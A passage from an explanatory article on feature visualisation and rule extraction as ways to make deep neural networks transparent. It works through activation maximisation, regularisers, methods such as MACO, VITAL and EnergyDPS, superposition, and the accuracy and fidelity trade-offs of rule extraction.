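# Feature visualisation and rule extraction as ways to make deep neural networks transparent, and what they cost in performance

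## Transparency, the two techniques, and what counts as a performance cost

Feature visualisation and rule extraction are two families of techniques for making deep neural networks understandable to people. Feature visualisation produces images or other inputs that some part of a network responds to strongly. Rule extraction restates a network's behaviour as IF-THEN rules or a decision tree. Both belong to explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to explain the outputs of machine-learning systems. Writers in this field often say that such techniques make a network transparent without reducing its performance. However, they use both "transparent" and "performance" in several senses, and the claim is more likely to be true in some senses than in others.

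### What a deep network is, and why it is opaque

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small, similar calculations. Its basic element is the unit, or neuron. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple fixed function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The result, a, is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, such as the pixels of a photograph or a patient's measurements. Each later layer receives the activations of the layer before it, and the last one produces the answer. The layers in between are called "hidden", and a deep network has several. Networks for images usually contain convolutional layers, which apply the same set of weights at every position in the picture. This produces a grid of activations called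 a channel. Because the whole grid comes from one set of weights, researchers often treat a channel as a single unit.

Training sets the weights automatically. It starts from random values, runs examples with known answers through the network, and measures how far the outputs are from those answers. A procedure called backpropagation calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and the training program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Many rounds of this produce a trained network.

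Even a tiny trained network is hard to read. In *xDNN(ASP)*, Trieu and Son (2026) trained one on a textbook problem, to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Their network has two hidden layers, of four and two units, with 18 weights and 7 biases in total. Few people would guess the task from those 25 numbers alone, and image classifiers have millions of them.

Deep networks are therefore commonly called "black boxes". Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that the term covers both functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and functions that a company keeps secret. Deep networks usually fit the term because they are complicated. Anyone can download a published network, inspect every weight, and still not know why it labels a photograph "dog".

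Opaque models can do harm. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) retells a case from a 2015 paper by Caruana and colleagues, in which a model of pneumonia patients' risk of death rated those who also had asthma as less likely to die. Fewer asthmatic patients did die, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given these patients less care. According to *RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018), the medical experts in that project knowingly accepted lower accuracy by preferring a simple statistical model to a neural network, because they thought it too risky to treat real patients using a model they could not inspect.

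Lipton considers three senses in which a model can be transparent. In the strictest, a person can hold the whole model in mind and work through every step of a prediction in reasonable time. In a looser sense, each part of the model has its own intuitive explanation. The third sense concerns the training procedure, for instance whether it can be proved to settle on a unique solution. No technique will make a network with millions of weights transparent in the strictest sense. Feature visualisation aims to make individual parts of the network understandable. Rule extraction builds a stand-in that a person might grasp whole if it is short, though Lipton notes that an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact network.

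### The two techniques in outline

Feature visualisation holds a network's weights fixed and changes the input, the reverse of training. *Feature Visualization* (2017), in the online journal *Distill*, demonstrates this on GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into categories. The procedure starts from random noise, computes how each pixel would have to change to raise a chosen unit's activation, alters the image slightly in that direction, and repeats. One unit in GoogLeNet yields pictures of several kinds of ball, and another yields cats, foxes and cars, which suggests that a unit need not represent a single idea. Without further constraints, the optimisation tends to produce meaningless noise that still activates the unit, so practical versions also favour natural-looking images. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) describes the purpose as finding out what information a network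 uses, to complement research on where in the network that information sits.

Rule extraction is the older technique. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) traces it to 1988 and reviews 89 papers. A typical result is the list of 22 rules that Ming and colleagues extracted from a network that predicts diabetes, using the records of 768 women of Pima Indian heritage. The first rule predicts diabetes if plasma glucose is above 176. The next four predict no diabetes, and the researchers inferred from them that the network rates women under 32 with a body mass index below 36.5 as unlikely to have the disease. Some extraction methods use the network's weights and hidden units. Others, including Ming and colleagues' method, use only the network's outputs for a large number of inputs. In rule-based learning, a related approach, the model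 itself consists of rules, so there is no separate network to explain.

### After the fact or by design, one decision or all of them

A post-hoc explanation is produced after training and leaves the network unchanged. A model that is transparent by design can be explained by its own workings, which Innani, You and colleagues (2026) call "intrinsic" in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*. Feature visualisation is normally post-hoc. So is much rule extraction, although El Mekkaoui and colleagues also describe methods that first prune or otherwise simplify the network to make the rules easier to obtain. Because these methods change the network, they may also change its accuracy.

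Post-hoc work dominates the field because black-box models often outperform interpretable ones, according to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) and *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026). Rudin disputes that the gap is general. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that a claim of interpretability "by design" needs the same testing as any post-hoc method. Their example is attention, a mechanism inside language models that many researchers took for a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on that view.

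Explanations can also be local or global. A local explanation accounts for one decision, such as a map of the pixels that most affected how the network labelled a photograph. It may not apply even to a very similar input. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel can produce a very different map. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across all inputs. The 22 diabetes rules are global because a final default rule covers every patient the earlier rules miss.

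Feature visualisation does not fit neatly into this division, because its pictures do not concern any particular decision, but each covers only one part of the network. A picture for an output unit comes closest to a global account. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, treat such a picture as a prototype of a whole class, but add that no single prototype fully represents a class that takes several distinct forms.

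### The claim and its premises

Ming and colleagues say that a most desirable advantage of model induction, which fits a readable model to an opaque one, is that it provides interpretability "without compromising the performance". Lipton had already written that researchers can interpret opaque models afterwards "without sacrificing predictive performance". Recent papers make similar claims. According to *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026), post-hoc explanation allows researchers "to keep high-performing black-box models" while recovering some account of their reasoning. A review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), reports a method that shrinks the rules extracted from image networks, often by more than 60%, "without reducing classification accuracy or model fidelity". In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) use simulated evolution to breed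 rule sets that imitate a network, and conclude that explainability "does not necessarily result in decreased performance".

These statements rest on different comparisons. Lipton and Ming and colleagues compare the network before and after someone explains it, and its performance stays the same because explaining it doesn't change it. The review compares larger rule sets with smaller ones. The statement from Kodavanti and colleagues rests on the same kind of comparison, since their evidence is that rule sets evolved under a penalty on length were often more accurate than those evolved without one. The same paper separately compares the rules with the network, and those results are more mixed.

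For a network to become transparent without loss, three things have to hold together:

1. People can understand the explanation.
2. The explanation is true of the network.
3. The system performs as well as it did before.

An explanation can be understandable but untrue. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausibility (how convincing people find an explanation) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning). They illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions because odd-looking highlights would make them suspicious, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in a courtroom,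 where a judge might rely on the stated reasons.

A surrogate, which is a simpler model built to imitate another, can also predict correctly while misrepresenting how the original works. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she has seen, so a surrogate could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race that the original never uses. She also argues that an explanation cannot match a black box perfectly, because people could then use the explanation instead of the black box. Her argument is fair for surrogates of large networks, but it has exceptions. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) describes specially built networks from which a logical formula can, under certain conditions, be read exactly. It contrasts them with ordinary post-hoc extraction, which it says has an "irreducible fidelity gap".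 Jacovi and Goldberg accept that explanations lose information and prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

There is some tension between preserving performance and getting a true explanation. Post-hoc methods preserve accuracy because they do not change training. But training only for good predictions does not push a network to organise its computations in terms people can follow. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) identifies this as the root cause of why post-hoc methods can succeed but are not guaranteed to.

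### Four kinds of cost

"Performance" in these papers nearly always means accuracy, the share of cases in which a model gives the true answer. One possible cost of transparency is that the model in use becomes less accurate. Another is that the explanation disagrees with the network. Researchers track this with fidelity, the share of cases in which the surrogate gives the same answer as the network, right or wrong. Other possible costs are computation and the time people spend making, checking and reading explanations.

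The diabetes example shows how much these can differ. The best network Ming and colleagues trained classified 74.0% of the test patients correctly, and extracting rules did not change that figure. In their separate benchmark on the same data, fidelity was just under 90%, so the rules and the network gave different answers for about one patient in ten. Creating a list of 40 rules from 7,000 samples took up to three minutes on a personal computer, and a larger job with 200,000 samples took about half an hour on a server. Nine volunteers had a 15-minute tutorial and five minutes of practice, then spent nearly 15 minutes on average on twelve tasks about a list of 20 rules. They got 120 of 126 answers right. Six of them were graduate students in computer science, and how doctors would have done is unknown.

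Reducing one of these costs can increase another. Ming and colleagues found that drawing more samples from the network generally raised fidelity but also made the rule lists much longer, leaving more to read. Some methods also require human effort before extraction starts. Trieu and Son mention one that needs domain experts to label data first. A global rule list has to be extracted only once, whereas local explanations have to be computed for every case. *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (2025) raises this computational burden as a concern for systems that handle many cases quickly.

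Reading the rules can help improve the network. Ming and colleagues used them to find a group of 62 patients for whom the network's accuracy was only 56%. They resampled that group to add 31 training examples and retrained the network, and average test accuracy rose from 72.4% to 75.5%. The test set had 192 patients, so the gain is about six more correct predictions.

Replacing the network with the extracted rules can change accuracy. Kodavanti and colleagues compared the two on three medical datasets, each split in three ways. On new patients whose measurements lay in the same range as the training data, the rules were less accurate in eight of the nine comparisons. In one breast cancer split, they scored 94.7% against the network's 100%. On patients with measurements more extreme than those in the training data, the rules were more accurate in seven of the nine comparisons, and in the same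 breast cancer split they scored 90.9% against the network's 75.9%.

A hospital that wants correct diagnoses should welcome that last result, but it also shows that the rules do not fully reproduce what the network does. Two models whose accuracy differs by 15 percentage points must give different answers on at least 15% of the cases. Rules that matched the network on every patient would also have scored 75.9%.

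## How feature visualisation works

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced the term "activation maximisation" for the optimisation behind feature visualisation, in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. An easier way to find out what a unit responds to is to search a dataset for the real images that activate it most, but a real image contains many things at once. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) gives the example of a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, where the photograph alone does not show whether the bird or the branch matters. An image optimised from noise should contain mostly what raises the activation.

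### The optimisation, step by step

Let x be the input and a(x) the activation it produces. Activation maximisation looks for

x* = arg max [a(x) − λR(x)]

where "arg max" means the x that makes the expression in brackets largest. R is the regulariser, a penalty that is large for images unlike natural ones, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

For a deep network, a(x) usually has many separate peaks, and no formula gives the highest. Programs therefore climb towards a nearby peak by gradient ascent. They start from an image of random noise and repeat four operations:

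1. Run the image through the network and record the activation.
2. Use backpropagation to calculate how fast the activation would rise or fall with each pixel value. These rates together form the gradient, ∂a/∂x.
3. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
4. Apply the regulariser, for instance by blurring the image slightly.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, write one such step as

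x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x)

where η is the step size and r is the regularising operation. Their images measure 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, so each step adjusts 154,587 numbers.

Different starting noise can lead to different peaks. Erhan and colleagues tested this on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. For each unit, most of the nine random starts produced roughly the same pattern. With 20-by-20-pixel patches, the patterns differed between starts, so one picture was not enough to characterise a unit.

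### A unit with two inputs

A very small unit can be worked out by hand. Suppose it computes a(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂, so that its weights are w = (3, −4). Without a penalty it has no best input, because raising x₁ and lowering x₂ increases the activation for ever. Now subtract λ times the squared length of the input, λ(x₁² + x₂²), which researchers call an L2 penalty. At the maximum the slope in each direction is zero:

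3 − 2λx₁ = 0 and −4 − 2λx₂ = 0

The solution is x* = w/(2λ). For λ = 2.5 this is (0.6, −0.8), and the activation there is 5.

Gradient ascent gets close to this point quickly. At (0.1, 0.1) the activation is −0.1 and the gradient, including the penalty, is (2.5, −4.5). A step of size 0.1 leads to (0.35, −0.35), where the activation is 2.45. Each further step halves the remaining distance to the optimum.

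The optimal input is a scaled copy of the unit's weights. Erhan and colleagues note that this holds for first-layer units in general, if the activation is taken before the function f is applied. They fixed the length of the input instead of penalising it, and fixing it at 1 would also give exactly (0.6, −0.8) here.

This describes the unit correctly, but the unit may never receive such an input. If x₁ and x₂ are brightness values, which cannot be negative, x₂ cannot be −0.8. The best possible input under the same penalty is then (0.6, 0), with an activation of only 1.8. Nearly two thirds of the original activation came from the impossible value of x₂.

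Erhan and colleagues faced this problem with the digits, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Forcing the optimised values into that range gave worse pictures, and they argued that a picture of what a unit responds to need not be a possible input. Many later networks receive images with the average training image subtracted, so a negative number means "darker than average". But their optimised inputs can still be unlike any real image in other ways.

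### Choosing what to maximise

The target can be any number the network computes, as long as its gradient can be backpropagated to the input. In a convolutional layer, it can be the activation at a single position or of a whole channel. The channel target favours images that repeat a pattern in many places, and *Feature Visualization* uses it for most of its pictures. DeepDream, a technique from 2015, maximises the squared activations of an entire layer, which exaggerates whatever the layer already detects in an image.

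For an output unit there are two options. A classifier first computes a raw score S for each class, also called a logit. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

P(class c) = exp(S_c) / Σ exp(S_k)

where the sum runs over all classes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximised the raw score, because an image can raise the probability of one class merely by lowering the scores of the others. For example, two classes with scores of 2 each have probabilities of 50%. Raising the first score to 4 lifts its probability to 88%, but so does lowering the second score to 0. When they tried maximising the probability, the results were less clear. *Feature Visualization* also found raw scores better, but suggests that softmax may simply be harder to optimise through.

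The raw score also has a drawback, because much of the evidence for one class may count for another. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image optimised for the raw score of "hartebeest" is likely to excite the "impala" unit strongly as well, since the two antelopes look alike. They prefer to optimise the probability when the aim is to find what is unique to a class.

### Why the result is often noise

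Gradient ascent without a regulariser produces noise. Nguyen and colleagues show an example, a fine-grained pattern that one classifier labels "bell pepper". If the search starts from a photograph instead, very small changes can change the classifier's answer, for example from "school bus" to "ostrich". Researchers call these altered images adversarial examples. In both cases the optimisation has still worked, since the activation really is high.

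The noise is "high-frequency", meaning values change sharply from one pixel to the next. In natural images, broad, gradual variation is much stronger than fine variation. Researchers do not fully understand why the gradient favours fine patterns, but *Feature Visualization* points to layers that skip positions as they scan the image or merge neighbouring positions. Backpropagation through these layers affects some pixels more than others, in a checkerboard pattern.

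Yosinski and colleagues offer another, tentative hypothesis. Some units in the first layer detect broad edges and others detect fine ones. Natural images contain more broad contrast, so the five units for the broadest edges had an average activation of 90, against 5.4 for the five units for the finest. The second layer may need larger weights on the weaker signals from fine edges to make use of both kinds. Backpropagation multiplies by those same weights on its way back to the pixels, so it would amplify changes that create fine patterns. Both mechanisms could contribute.

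### Penalties, blurring and random shifts

Simonyan and colleagues believed they were the first to apply activation maximisation to convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They used the L2 penalty from the two-input example, which prevents extreme pixel values but penalises a fine pattern no more than a broad one of the same strength.

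Other regularisers target high frequencies directly. A total variation penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and blurring the image every few steps has a similar effect. Both also weaken real edges, which a bilateral filter preserves better while smoothing the image.

Yosinski and colleagues combined blurring and an L2 penalty with two rules that set unimportant pixels to zero. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and chose four by looking at the pictures. Their favourite used a blur every fourth step, a very weak L2 penalty and neither of the pixel rules. They found that people could guess the class from a set of such pictures in nearly every case. However, they had chosen settings that made the pictures recognisable, and a recognisable picture is not necessarily the one that best represents the unit.

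With random transformations, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step and computes the gradient for the altered version. Over many steps, this favours images that keep the activation high on average across the alterations. A noise pattern that depends on the exact position of each pixel no longer produces a high activation after a small shift, whereas a dog's ear remains recognisable. *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and then shifts it again by up to 8 pixels.

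Stronger transformations can also reveal a pattern that the optimisation had missed. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualises features inside diffusion models, which generate images. One feature produced a muddy texture resembling a crowd under weak regularisation, but a cable-like structure under stronger transformations. Real images that activated the feature also contained this structure. Adding noise during the optimisation was less reliable, improving some pictures and making others worse.

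These measures mainly improve local detail. A picture for "bell pepper" may still show pieces of shiny green skin scattered across the image. Nguyen and colleagues give two possible explanations, which can't be told apart from the picture alone. The network may recognise peppers by their skin and never have learned their overall shape, or it may have learned the shape, but adding more skin is the easiest way to raise the score when each pixel changes separately.

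### Learned image generators

One way to get whole objects is to stop adjusting pixels directly. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2016 method that uses a second network, a generator G, which has learned to turn a code h of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image. The optimisation adjusts the code:

h* = arg max [a(G(h)) − λR(h)]

The gradient passes back through the network under study and then through the generator to the code. Changing one number in the code can alter many pixels together, so the pictures have more natural colours and more coherent shapes.

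The method can find only images that the generator can produce. These images also varied little and looked much like the nine real images that activated each unit most strongly. A later version produced more varied images by adding a learned prior that favours realistic codes and a little random noise at every step.

### Changing the coordinates

*Feature Visualization* describes a way to improve the pictures without a generator, by adjusting waves instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of broad and fine waves, and the Fourier transform calculates how much of each wave it contains. The program adjusts these amounts and converts them into pixels each time it passes the image to the network. It scales the waves so that broad and fine ones count equally, although broad ones are much stronger in natural images. It also replaces red, green and blue with three colour mixtures that vary independently.

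An example with two neighbouring pixels shows why this helps. The pixels can be described by their sum s and their difference d. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so s varies more than d, say ten times as much. If the program stores u = s/10 instead of s, the activation changes ten times as fast with u as with s, so ordinary gradient ascent changes u by ten times as much as it would have changed s. Because s = 10u, each change in u then moves s ten times as far. A step therefore moves s 100 times as far as before and d the same distance as before, so smooth changes build up faster than noise.

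This technique is called preconditioning. Every image still produces the same activation, so the peaks stay in place, but the search takes a different route and may reach a different peak. It is unclear whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser. The pictures in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 steps, and the search seemed to keep improving with many more steps, which suggests that it had not reached a peak. But preconditioning appeared to reduce noise even with all other regularisers switched off.

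Researchers still use these techniques. *SALVE* (2025) starts from noise and combines an L2 penalty, total variation and random transformations. It visualises features from a sparse autoencoder rather than single units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a layer's activations as many features, few of which are active at once. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) also visualises such features, using Fourier coordinates.

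### How much of the picture comes from the regulariser

*Feature Visualization* places these methods on a spectrum. Optimisation without a regulariser is at one end. It depends only on the network but often yields noise. Real images from a dataset are at the other end. They look natural but may contain things that merely accompany what the unit detects. Learned generators are close to the dataset end. They make the most realistic pictures, but it can be unclear what came from the network and what from the generator. For example, if a unit detects only a dog's snout, a generator that has learned that snouts belong to dogs may draw the whole dog.

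Simple penalties can also add content to a visualisation. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* uses a penalty that favours dark backgrounds, so a dark background in its images is not evidence that the feature responds more strongly to darkness.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that every regulariser of this kind contains a hidden assumption about which images are common. Maximising a(x) − λR(x) gives the same answer as maximising

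exp(a(x)) × exp(−λR(x))

and the second factor behaves like a probability for each image, known as a prior. For the two-input unit, the L2 penalty amounts to assuming that inputs follow a bell curve centred on zero, so that negative values are as common as positive ones. If real inputs are never negative, that assumption is wrong, and it allows the impossible value of −0.8.

### Vision transformers and MACO

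Many newer image networks are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and represent each one as a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, the tokens exchange information through attention. Each position in the token's list can be treated like a channel in a convolutional layer. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) choose one position, combine its values across all tokens, and adjust the image's Fourier coordinates to maximise the result. Class scores can be maximised in the same way as in a convolutional network.

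Zhu and Cangelosi compared three convolutional networks with one vision transformer. The pictures for "ladybug" had red and black spots in all four, but the transformer's were more diffuse and had no clear outlines. Zhu and Cangelosi think this reflects the way transformers combine information from the whole image. The visualisation method may also be partly responsible.

*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence for that second explanation. Fel and colleagues used the Fourier method to make ten pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes from a vision transformer. On average, the pictures contained far more high-frequency energy than real photographs. They did not see this in older networks, and report that adding more random transformations did not solve it.

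Their own method, MACO, prevents the excess by design. Every wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. MACO sets all magnitudes to their average over a collection of natural images and adjusts only the phases, φ:

φ* = arg max E[a(τ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})))]

Here r stands for the fixed magnitudes, F⁻¹ turns the waves into pixels, and E is the average over random transformations τ. The only transformations are cropping the image, on average to about a quarter, and adding slight noise. Fel and colleagues fixed the magnitudes because people recognise objects mainly by phase. The magnitudes also determine the input's overall length, so MACO in effect brings back the fixed length that Erhan and colleagues used in 2009, but applies it to each frequency separately and has no λ to tune.

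MACO also tracks the gradients during the optimisation. It uses them to make areas of the finished picture transparent if they had little effect on the network.

Making the pictures more natural lowers the activation. On FlexiViT, a vision transformer, pictures made with the full MACO method reached a class score of 5.1. When Fel and colleagues removed the transparency, the crops and the noise, the score rose to 11.7, but the pictures became less similar to real images of the class. Fel and colleagues also warn that some flaws in a network might be visible only in pictures with an unnatural mix of frequencies, which MACO cannot produce.

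### VITAL: matching real activations

Maximising activation encourages repetition, because another copy of a pattern often raises the activation further. Görgün and colleagues' method, VITAL, therefore searches instead for an image that produces a similar distribution of activations to a set of real reference images. For an output unit, the references are randomly chosen images of its class. For a unit inside the network, they are the patches of training images that activate it most, each from a different image.

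VITAL compares activations after sorting them. Suppose a channel has four positions, and the generated image produces activations of 9, 1, 8 and 7. The reference images, once sorted and averaged, give 9, 2, 1 and 0. VITAL pairs the highest with the highest, the second highest with the second highest, and so on, so the four positions get targets of 9, 0, 2 and 1. The error is the average squared difference:

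(0² + 1² + 6² + 6²) / 4 = 18.25

Reducing this error leaves the strongest response unchanged and lowers the 8 and the 7, which might come from unwanted copies of the same pattern. The program sums this error over several layers, adds small L2 and total variation penalties, and changes the image to reduce the total. Sorting discards the positions, so the method only indirectly controls where things appear. This may be one reason Görgün and colleagues still had trouble with complex spatial arrangements.

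Reference images can introduce irrelevant content. If most photographs of birds include grass, the grass will activate some channels even when the target unit responds only to beaks. For units inside the network, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributed to the target unit.

To visualise an output unit, the standard version of VITAL uses the class label to select reference images, then compares the picture with them in earlier layers. The pictures still excite the right unit, even though the error doesn't include the class score. ResNet50, a convolutional network, assigned 99.9% of its VITAL pictures to the intended class, but only 29.4% of its MACO pictures. For a large vision transformer, the figures were 99.8% and 44.3%. However, six other classifiers recognised between 82% and 97% of the MACO pictures that Fel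 and colleagues made from a similar convolutional network, so the outcome evidently depends a lot on the network and the settings.

People also rated VITAL's pictures as clearer than MACO's. However, VITAL uses real images, which puts it close to the dataset end of the spectrum. Its picture of a class reflects what photographs of that class have in common inside the network, and the class unit may use only part of that.

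### EnergyDPS: many typical images instead of one extreme image

Zhou and colleagues object to looking for a single best image. With many variables, the most probable combination can be very unlike a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but almost every sequence contains dozens of tails. The image with the highest penalised activation can be atypical in the same way.

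They propose to describe a feature by how it changes the distribution of natural images, p(x). They look for a new distribution, q(x), in which the average activation reaches a chosen level and which otherwise stays as close to p(x) as possible. Their measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q. The solution is

q(x) = p(x) exp(βa(x)) / Z

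where β grows with the chosen activation level and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

For example, suppose 90% of natural images give a feature an activation of 0, 9% give it 1, and 1% give it 3. With β = 1, the shares become about 67%, 18% and 15%. With β = 2, they become 16%, 12% and 72%, so most of the weight is now on the rare images that activate the feature most. An image that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, however strongly it would activate the feature, so if negative brightness never occurs, this method cannot return (0.6, −0.8).

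In practice, nobody has a formula for the distribution of natural images. EnergyDPS, the method that Zhou and colleagues built on this idea, approximates it with a diffusion model. Such a model has learned to remove noise from images, and it can create a new image by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up over many steps. EnergyDPS adds a push towards higher activation at each step:

1. The diffusion model predicts what the current noisy image would look like without noise.
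2. It uses this prediction to produce a slightly less noisy image, as it normally would.
3. The network under study processes the predicted clean image, and backpropagation finds how to change the noisy image to raise the feature's activation.
4. The program adds a small multiple of that change to the image from the second operation.

Different starting noise produces different images, so a user can see a range of things that activate the feature. Earlier methods steered diffusion models with text prompts, which limited them to what a prompt could express.

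Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on sparse features from a convolutional version of the image network DINOv3. For 100 randomly chosen features that were often strongly active, they adjusted EnergyDPS and MACO to reach similar activations, averaging 16.2 and 16.5 respectively. EnergyDPS scored higher on two automatic measures of image quality, but these don't measure whether an image represents the feature correctly. EnergyDPS is slower than ordinary activation maximisation and needs more memory.

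Zhou and colleagues' method also brings back a learned image generator, which Fel and colleagues had avoided because they could not separate its contribution from the network's. Zhou and colleagues regard closeness to natural images as part of what makes an explanation understandable, but accept that their method may miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. That may matter little to someone who wants to know how a unit behaves on ordinary photographs. Optimisation with little or no regularisation is more useful for finding inputs that could fool the network, because the noise it produces is such an input.

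## What the pictures show, and which parts of a network to picture

Many of the best-known pictures come from GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1. After a few ordinary convolutional layers, this network has nine blocks, each with several layers side by side. In *Feature Visualization*, Chris Olah and colleagues sort pictures of its units into five stages: edges in the first layer, textures in the first block, more complex patterns in the third block, parts of objects in the fourth and fifth, and objects in the sixth and seventh. This order is plausible because each layer can only combine what earlier layers have detected. But the labels are broad, and some units don't fit them.

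### Dog heads or fur

A single picture of a unit can mislead. Unit 143 in the third block seems to detect mostly fur texture, but its picture suggests a dog-head detector because it contains eyes and downward-curving edges, like the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then made several pictures of the unit together, adding a "diversity term" that rewards differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and one had upward-curving edges. Real images broadly confirmed the fur-texture interpretation, and one of them was a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

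To measure how different two pictures are, the program takes every pair of channels i and j in a layer and computes

G_ij = Σ a_i(p) a_j(p)

where a_i(p) is the activation of channel i at position p, and the sum runs over all positions. G records which channels are active in the same places. The program compares the G tables of two pictures by cosine similarity, which is 1 when all their entries are in the same proportions, and penalises high similarity.

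Suppose a layer has two channels and two positions. Picture A activates the first channel at one position and the second channel at the other, each with a strength of 1. Picture B activates both channels at the same position, also with a strength of 1. The entries of G are (1, 0, 0, 1) for A and (1, 1, 1, 1) for B, and the similarity between the two sets is about 0.71. Swapping the two positions in A leaves its G unchanged, so the program can't improve its score just by moving a pattern.

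Pushing the pictures to differ from one another can also add irrelevant content, such as eyes. The absence of something from a picture is therefore better evidence than its presence. If a picture without eyes still activates the unit strongly, eyes are not necessary for that response.

### Mixed units and superposition

"Fur texture" describes all the pictures of unit 143. The pictures of unit 55, in the seventh block, show cats, foxes and cars, and no similar description covers them all. Researchers call such a mixed unit "polysemantic".

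One explanation for mixed units is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the presence of a car. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) summarise the idea for language models by saying that each feature has its own direction, or particular combination of activations, and that these directions overlap and do not line up with single units.

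For example, suppose two units, whose activations can be negative, have to represent three things:

- a cat as (1, 0)
- a car as (0.6, 0.8)
- a ball as (−0.6, 0.8)

The first unit responds to cats and cars, and the second to cars and balls. A picture optimised for the second unit might show a car, a ball or both, since the two together raise its activation to 1.6.

Later layers can still distinguish the car, the cat and the ball. To test for a car, a unit can multiply the two activations by 0.6 and 0.8 and add the results. This gives 1 for a car, 0.6 for a cat and 0.28 for a ball. If the unit then subtracts 0.6 and replaces negative results with zero, only the car gives a positive result, 0.4. Similar tests work for the cat and the ball.

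The method fails when several things appear at once. A cat and a ball together produce (0.4, 0.8), for which the car test gives 0.88 before the subtraction. The network would detect a car that is not there, and the other two tests would miss the cat and the ball. Superposition works well only if features rarely occur together.

If real networks work this way, a picture of a single unit can be correct but of little use. The second unit in the example responds to cars and balls, but the network uses it only in combination with the first.

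### Directions as targets

Activation maximisation works equally well for a direction, where the target is a weighted sum of several activations. When Olah and colleagues added a unit for black-and-white images to a unit for mosaics, they got a black-and-white mosaic.

Choosing which direction to picture is difficult. One early study found random directions as meaningful as single units, while another found single units interpretable more often than random directions. Olah and colleagues thought that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than units, and they hand-picked the directions they published. They wrote in 2017 that researchers had almost no idea how to select meaningful directions.

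Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find such directions automatically. A typical one takes a layer's activations x and computes

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

where f contains the features and x̂ is a reconstruction of x. W, V, b and c are learned. Training reduces the reconstruction error while penalising feature activity.

In the two-unit example, an autoencoder could learn the three tests as its three features. For a car, the car feature would output 0.4, and V would multiply this by 2.5 times the car direction to recover (0.6, 0.8). A car now raises the target more than a cat or a ball of the same strength, whereas the second unit's output did not distinguish cars from balls.

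*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports interpretable features in image encoders, image generators and models that combine images with text. However, nobody knows in advance which features a real network has, and the autoencoder's reconstruction of the network's activations is never perfect, so each feature's meaning needs checking.

### Golf balls, churches and petrol pumps

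In *SALVE*, Vegard Flovik adapted ResNet-18, a convolutional network, to ten classes of photographs, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer before the classification layer. He looked for features consistently active for one class. The picture for the main "golf ball" feature first developed circular shapes and then the dimpled texture of golf balls.

To check the features, Flovik used heat maps showing which regions of a photograph activated each one. In a photograph of a golf ball, the main feature was activated by the whole ball, another by its surface, and two others by different parts of the club. For a "tower" feature, he also looked at the test images that activated it most, which were churches and petrol pumps with tower-like shapes.

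Finally, he weakened features by editing the network's last layer. Each weight w became

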